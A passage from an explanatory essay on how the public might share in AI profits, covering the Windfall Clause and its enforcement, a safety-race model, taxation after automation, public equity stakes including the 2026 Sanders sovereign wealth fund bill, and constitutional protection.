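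A distributor that the company owned, as Anthropic owns its Public Benefit Fund, would offer no protection, because the company would control both sides of the contract. A better idea, which O'Keefe and colleagues borrow from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, is to give an outside organization the right to monitor the distributor's managers and sue them if they neglect the distributor's purpose.

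Insolvency poses a limited risk, because a bankrupt company is unlikely to be earning a windfall. If the company had missed payments in earlier years, the distributor would usually be paid only after lenders with a claim on particular assets. An English court can reverse a transfer if the company made it at far too low a price in order to keep property from its creditors. But the distributor would first have to show that it was a creditor and that the price was too low, and unfinished technology is difficult to value.

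### When companies would want to join

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a mathematical model to examine whether companies would sign the clause. In the model, companies race to build an AI system that transforms the economy. Each company chooses how much care to take, and more care slows it down. The winner's level of safety, from 0 to 1, is the probability of avoiding a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

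Winning without a disaster is worth 1. A losing company gets $1-e$, where $e$ measures how much it minds a rival winning. If $e$ is 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster. When the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety is

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead in capability over the next company. A company with a bigger lead can afford to be more careful.

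A Windfall Clause makes the winner donate a share $\tau$ of the prize. The companies consider these donations $w$ times as bad as a disaster, so $w$ is low if they like the causes. Losing now hurts less, because part of the prize goes to something the losers value too. The effect is the same as replacing $e$ with

$$e' = e \times \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau w}$$

Suppose $e$ is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. Without a clause, the leader's safety is 0.4. If everyone has promised half the prize to causes with a $w$ of 0.2, $e'$ is about 0.28 and safety rises to 0.72. The winner now values the prize at 0.9 instead of 1 but is much more likely to survive, so its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65.

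The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. In the main example, two companies would both agree in advance to give away the entire prize if $w$ were at most about 0.4. Companies become more willing when the race is more dangerous, for instance because there are more competitors.

Bova and colleagues call the promise credible because they find that companies would rarely want to leave after learning who was ahead. But under their own formulas, a leader whose advantage is at least $e$ can already be fully safe without the clause, so the clause only costs it money unless it likes donating that money as much as keeping it. In the main example, where capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the leader is that far ahead in about 56% of races.

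The model also ends when somebody wins, and it assumes that the winner pays. It gives rivals a good reason to sign while they fear one another, but it does not address the commitment problem after the race, when the winner has nothing left to gain from the others' restraint.

### Would investors go elsewhere?

Investors choosing between two otherwise equal developers would prefer the one that had not promised to give away part of its largest profits. Suppose a project returns 20% a year before tax. A 25% corporate tax leaves 15%. If the company also owes 20% of its pre-tax profit under the clause and can't deduct that payment from its taxable profit, 11% is left, and at the 50% rate only 5%. At these lower returns, some projects would no longer be worth funding.

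As long as a windfall is unlikely, the clause should hardly affect what investors will pay for shares. For when a windfall becomes more likely, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company could pay the distributor in shares and sell new investors a separate class with a prior claim on the windfall. That protects the new investors only by weakening the promise. If new shares were exempt from the clause, a startup could issue so many of them that the original shares made up 1% of the company, and the top rate of 50% would in effect become 0.5%.

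Requiring every competitor to sign, as in the model, would remove the disadvantage, at least until a new competitor appeared. But if companies encouraged one another to sign, the British competition authority might treat this as an agreement to compete less. It could then fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, and the contracts would be void. The law student thinks this unlikely but advises companies not to publicize their signatures loudly. A company that followed this advice would lose much of the goodwill that was its main reason to sign.

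### Has anyone signed?

No leading developer has announced that it has signed a Windfall Clause, although OpenAI helped to fund the 2020 report.

Later work has focused on who would receive the money. One of the original report's sketches was a Windfall Trust that would benefit every living person equally, and a project of that name is now trying to work out how to set one up. The Future of Life Institute describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity and might start with a small part of the wealth from AI, so it might not have to wait for a company to reach 1% of world output.

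Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a talk by Anna Yelizarova, proposes paying the poorest people first and gradually raising the minimum income. The $209 billion from the earlier example would give about $260 to each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, ten times what they would get if it were divided equally among everyone in the world. The project is still working on how the trust would be governed and how its money would reach people.

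### Suing a company that powerful

A trust could be the independent recipient the contract needs, but it would have to survive for years before any windfall and then be willing to sue the company that was its main funder. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the recipient's legal fees and give it any AI system that would help the company in court. They also recommend choosing courts in a country with stable institutions.

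They concede that this may not be enough. A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world, and it might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. If it ignored a judgment, the distributor would need a government to seize its assets.

The British government might prefer to tax the windfall and keep the money at home, because the clause would send most of it abroad. *England & Wales & Windfalls* raises the possibility that ministers who wanted such a tax would press the competition authority to declare the contract void. The company might not fight the decision, since a single fine could cost it less than sharing its profits every year.

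## Taxes, public ownership and constitutional protection

A government can claim part of AI profits without a company's consent by taxing the company, taking some of its shares, or writing people's entitlement into a constitution. But these measures work only if the government can still collect revenue once wages are a small part of national income and companies have had time to move.

### A tax system that rests on wages

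Rich countries raise much of their money from wages, through income tax and payroll contributions. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out how this source dries up. If $\ell$ is the labor share, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of national output, is

$$\frac{\ell}{1+\varepsilon\ell}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people respond to the tax. A value of 0.5 means they work 0.5% less when the share of each dollar they keep falls by 1%.

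All American taxes together bring in about 25% of output. Suppose a country also needs 25%, takes 30% of wages, and gets the rest by taxing capital income, meaning profits, interest and rent. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the figures are:

| Labor share | Raised by the 30% wage tax (% of output) | Most that any wage tax could raise (% of output) | Tax on capital income needed to reach 25% of output |
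|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 19.5 | 49 | 16% |
| 30% | 9 | 26 | 23% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 4.9 | 25% |

In the last row, even a 98% tax on wages would raise less than a fifth of what the government needs. The tax on capital income, however, never has to go above 25%, because there is so much more capital income to tax. (This ignores any investment that the tax discourages.)

Output might also grow. If it had grown twentyfold by the last row, the wage tax would bring in 30 for every 19.5 it brings in today. Korinek and Lockwood accept that revenue from wages could rise in absolute terms. But far more people would need support from it, and they would compare themselves with much richer owners.

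### What a government could tax instead

| Tax | After full automation | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption, including AI services that households buy | Raises money as long as owners spend their income | Moving doesn't help much, because the buyer's country collects the tax |
| AI usage, for example per token (the small pieces of text that models process) | Fades away | Charge less for AI and more for something else |
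| Capital income, computing hardware and robots | Grows with capital's share of income | Build abroad, or report profits in a tax haven |
| Land and energy | Raises some money, but natural resources now earn less than 5% of income | Land cannot move, but a new data center can go where energy is cheaper |

A tax authority enforces all of these, and in most countries an ordinary vote of the legislature can repeal them.

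Korinek and Lockwood favor consumption taxes for as long as people do most of the consuming. A constant consumption tax takes the same proportion whether someone spends now or in ten years, so it does not discourage saving. It also reaches people who live on dividends. They roughly estimate that a 37.5% rate would replace every tax the United States now collects.

The weakness of a tax on spending is that the very rich spend little of what they earn. An owner with an income of $1 billion who spends $10 million would pay $3.75 million, less than 0.4% of that income. In theory the owner's family would pay the rest when it spends the fortune, but that could take generations, and every legislature in the meantime would have to keep the tax.

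In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything, so the government has to tax AI capital directly. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow and be taxed later. In their simplest model, the best annual rate is about 4% of the capital, including its returns. In a variant with fast growth, it is about 11%. They assume that the government can still collect the tax, but collection may be the harder problem when the government is taxing the most powerful organizations in the economy.

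Growiec and colleagues expect computing hardware and robots to become the scarce input after full automation, because AI software would be plentiful but could not run without machines. Nearly all income would therefore go to the owners of physical capital, while software's share, and with it the revenue from a token tax, would shrink toward zero. They conclude that the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are shared ownership of capital and a basic income paid from capital taxes. A fixed $1,000 a month would mean little in an economy twenty times as large, so the basic income would have to rise with capital income, and owners would have a reason to lobby for slower increases.

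The two papers seem to disagree about taxing computing hardware. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly leave it untaxed until the second stage, because a tax discourages companies from building more. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave such reactions out of their model, so they can rank policies by how much each reduces inequality but not by how much it reduces growth.

In principle, a government could avoid this cost by taxing only rents, the profits above what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile. But suppose ten developers each risk $10 billion and only one succeeds, earning $100 billion. The winner's profit looks like rent, although the investors as a group have only broken even. If they had expected a heavy tax on the winner, they would not have invested.

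Growiec and colleagues think taxes on capital would need international cooperation to keep companies from leaving. They describe two ways to reduce the benefit of leaving. One is to base a company's contribution on its sales in the country, wherever its headquarters are. The other, proposed in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is for governments to cap the production of computing hardware and robots, auction permits to build them and pay out the revenue as a dividend. Companies would pay before they built anything, which makes evasion harder, but if only one country did this, they could still build their factories elsewhere.

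### Three kinds of ownership

A government that owns shares does not have to calculate a company's profit each year. Korinek and Lockwood also value shares as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people still have their wages. If AI replaces most workers, the shares should pay well just as wage taxes collapse. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to the disclosure for *Public finance in the age of AI*, though Anthropic had no input into the analysis.)

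A state-run fund holds the shares for everyone, and the legislature decides how to spend the returns. This is simple to manage, but citizens own no shares individually, and Alaska's experience shows how easily a legislature can divert a dividend to other purposes.

Under universal basic capital, each person holds shares or a right to income from them. Growiec and colleagues stress that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, or the shares would end up with the rich again. At Cheshunt, for example, some small owners may have had to sell the plots they received at enclosure. But a holding that nobody can sell is less like the property that rich people own, so the rich have less reason to defend it on principle.

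*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes distributing power as well as wealth, because a government that pays people can later stop paying them. Each citizen would have a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, and only that citizen could activate that portion or lease it to others. Citizens could then withhold computing power as workers now withhold labor.

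This is the only one of the three proposals meant to replace the lost bargaining power itself, but it would probably give individuals very little of it. If the keys covered 20% of a country's computing power and one holder in ten refused to lease, the supply would fall by 2%. Holders would need something like a union, and those with no other income could not keep refusing for long. Companies could also build new data centers without the locks, unless the law gave citizens a share of all future hardware and someone inspected it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the idea only a few sentences and do not address these problems.

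### The Sanders bill

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to give the American public half of the country's large AI companies. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, sets out how it would work:

- A company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics would owe a one-time tax of 50% of its equity, payable in shares. The tax would fall due within 90 days of the bill's enactment, or of the company's qualifying later.
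- A company with other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public received shares only in the AI business.
- Seven commissioners would manage the shares and vote them. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party.
- The fund would pay out 5% of its market value each year for direct payments and public services.
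- A company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if it kept its management in the United States or mostly the same shareholders.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says the first year's payment would be more than $1,000 for everyone in America. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and paying $1,000 each to about 340 million people would use nearly all of it. Funding for the health care, education and housing that Sanders also mentions would have to wait until the companies grew.

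The bill had no other official cosponsors in June, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. But the Trump administration was also interested in public stakes. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that the president would meet AI companies about giving Americans equity. His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but it had no legal mechanism for doing this with AI companies. Fortune reported that the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use the stake. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a state fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts owned by individual children.

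### Objections to public stakes

Critics told The Center Square that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. Korinek and Lockwood explain the economics behind such fears. An unexpected one-time tax on existing wealth discourages nothing, because the owners have already invested, but investors will expect the government to do it again. Under the Sanders bill they could be certain of it, because every new company would owe half its shares once its AI sales reached $200 million. Suppose a startup would cost $600 million to build and has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $10 billion. Its expected value to investors is $1 billion without the tax and $500 million with it, so the tax would stop them from funding it.

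American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* adds that the $200 million threshold would probably cover many firms besides the industry leaders. Norway's heavy tax on oil companies has not driven them away, but those companies cannot move the oil elsewhere.

Taking payment in shares avoids one valuation problem, because the government gets half of the company whatever it is worth. The problem returns when a company like Google has to split off its AI business within 90 days, because its managers would have a strong motive to leave the most valuable assets in the part the public doesn't own.

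The fund would also need cash to make its payments. If the companies paid no dividends, it would have to sell 5% of its shares every year, however fast the share price rose. After ten years, the public's stake would have fallen from 50% to about 30%, and its voting power would have fallen too.

Sanders wants the commissioners to use their votes to block decisions that harm the public, while American Action Forum expects political control to give officials in the boardroom perverse incentives. The bill directs the commissioners to promote worker welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and financial solvency. These goals give them wide latitude to justify whatever the politicians who appointed them want.

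A government that owns half the industry loses money when it regulates the industry strictly. If a safety rule reduced the companies' value by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and each person's payment would fall by about $100 a year. Voters would notice that and might press the commissioners to oppose the rule. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public stake partly as insurance against regulation. Taxing profits creates a similar but milder conflict. A government that collects 21% of a company's profits also loses money when they fall, but a tax gives no official a vote on the company's decisions.

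### Making a share hard to take back

An ordinary majority could repeal the Sanders bill the year after passing it. A constitutional amendment would be much safer. Changing the US Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states, so 13 states could block a repeal, but they could also block the amendment itself.

Entrenchment also preserves mistakes. If a constitution guaranteed citizens the revenue from a token tax, and Growiec and colleagues are right about the tax's future, the payments could dwindle to nothing even if courts enforced the guarantee. A guaranteed percentage of all capital income would last better, but judges would have to decide what counts as income, and a legislature could underfund the agency that collects it. Entrenchment protects only what the text covers, and Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal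 but not the dividend.

If citizens hold individual title to their shares, they can also sue to protect them. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation, so Congress could not cancel shares that citizens owned, but it can tax those shares. Existing shareholders would probably challenge the Sanders bill as a taking disguised as a tax. If they lost, a later Congress could use the same method to take back the shares that citizens had received.

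Independent trustees also help, because they can vote, sue and object publicly on behalf of people who are too scattered to act. Long fixed terms keep one government from replacing all the trustees. But governments choose new trustees when those terms end and can change their instructions, and fixed terms protect trustees only if courts uphold them. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several commissions that Congress had designed to be independent.

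If all three were used together, a hostile government would have to defeat judges, owners and trustees rather than just one of them. This would delay the government, which matters if voters can use the time to replace it. The delay would matter much less if the state no longer needed its citizens, because judges and trustees both rely on officials to carry out their decisions.

### People in other countries

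A national fund has no obligation to people abroad. If the Sanders fund's first $350 billion were divided among everyone on earth, each person would receive about $44, compared with $1,000 each if it were divided among Americans alone. No American politician would win votes by proposing the global division.

In the model by Growiec and colleagues, income leaves the country when foreigners own the AI and the machines. Inequality at home may fall because the country has fewer rich owners, but everyone there is poorer than if the income had stayed. They note that it makes no difference to the people left behind whether the income goes to foreign shareholders or to AI systems acting for themselves.

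A country without AI companies can still tax the AI services its residents buy, though customers may bear much of the tax through higher prices. It could also buy shares in foreign AI companies, if it had money to spare and the companies' home governments allowed it. Otherwise its people depend on a treaty or on charity. Voluntary promises have an advantage over national laws here, because the OpenAI Foundation can spend money in any country, while Congress has little reason to spend money abroad.

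### Acting early or waiting

The strongest argument for acting early is that people have bargaining power now that they may later lose. Workers can still strike, their taxes pay for government, and companies need public approval for data centers and share sales. If full automation removes some of this leverage, people will get worse terms later, even if everyone by then agrees on the facts. They may never regain that leverage, whereas a government can repeal a tax that proves unnecessary.

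Some policies also work only early on. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz on taxing machines that replace workers, to encourage inventions that make workers more useful. Such a tax could help preserve labor's bargaining power, but it stops working once labor has lost most of its value.

The price of a stake in OpenAI already reflects the chance that the company's value will grow tenfold, so buying shares early is less of a bargain than it looks. An early buyer gets insurance and should expect to pay a fair price for it.

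One argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows how large the gains will be or who will lose. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) show how much the right tax depends on these unknowns. In their model, AI replaces some workers and raises the pay of the people who build it. If a monopoly controls AI, its profits are at first too small to compensate the losers, so the government also has to tax the workers who gain. Later, a tax on the profits alone is enough.

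How the tax rate should change over time also depends on the goal. If the goal is to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, the rate on those who gain from AI should rise and then fall, because a small share of their much larger income will eventually be enough. The rate should keep rising if the goal is to give all workers an equal share of the growth. A legislature that fixed a rate now could easily choose the wrong one, and might discourage the investment expected to produce the gains.

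Governments have also managed to act late in the past. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that they created the welfare state, the modern income tax and value-added taxes in response to major economic changes, "sometimes belatedly". People who lose their jobs will still be able to vote, so they could demand new taxes once the need is obvious. Amodei's proposal similarly delays most of its new taxes until AI has permanently reduced the demand for labor.

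The historical argument is weaker than it seems, because the governments that built those systems needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Parliament's cut to poor relief in 1834 shows that economic change can also lead to less support when the people affected cannot vote. The argument about uncertainty is better, but it counts mainly against fixing tax rates early. A legislature could decide now who will be entitled to a share and who will enforce it, and set the rates later.

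It could also tie the payments to events, for example by having a tax on capital income rise automatically whenever the labor share falls below 50%. Companies that thought mass automation unlikely would expect to lose little by accepting this. But someone would have to measure the labor share, and a government that wanted to avoid paying could change the definition of wages without amending the law that set up the payments.
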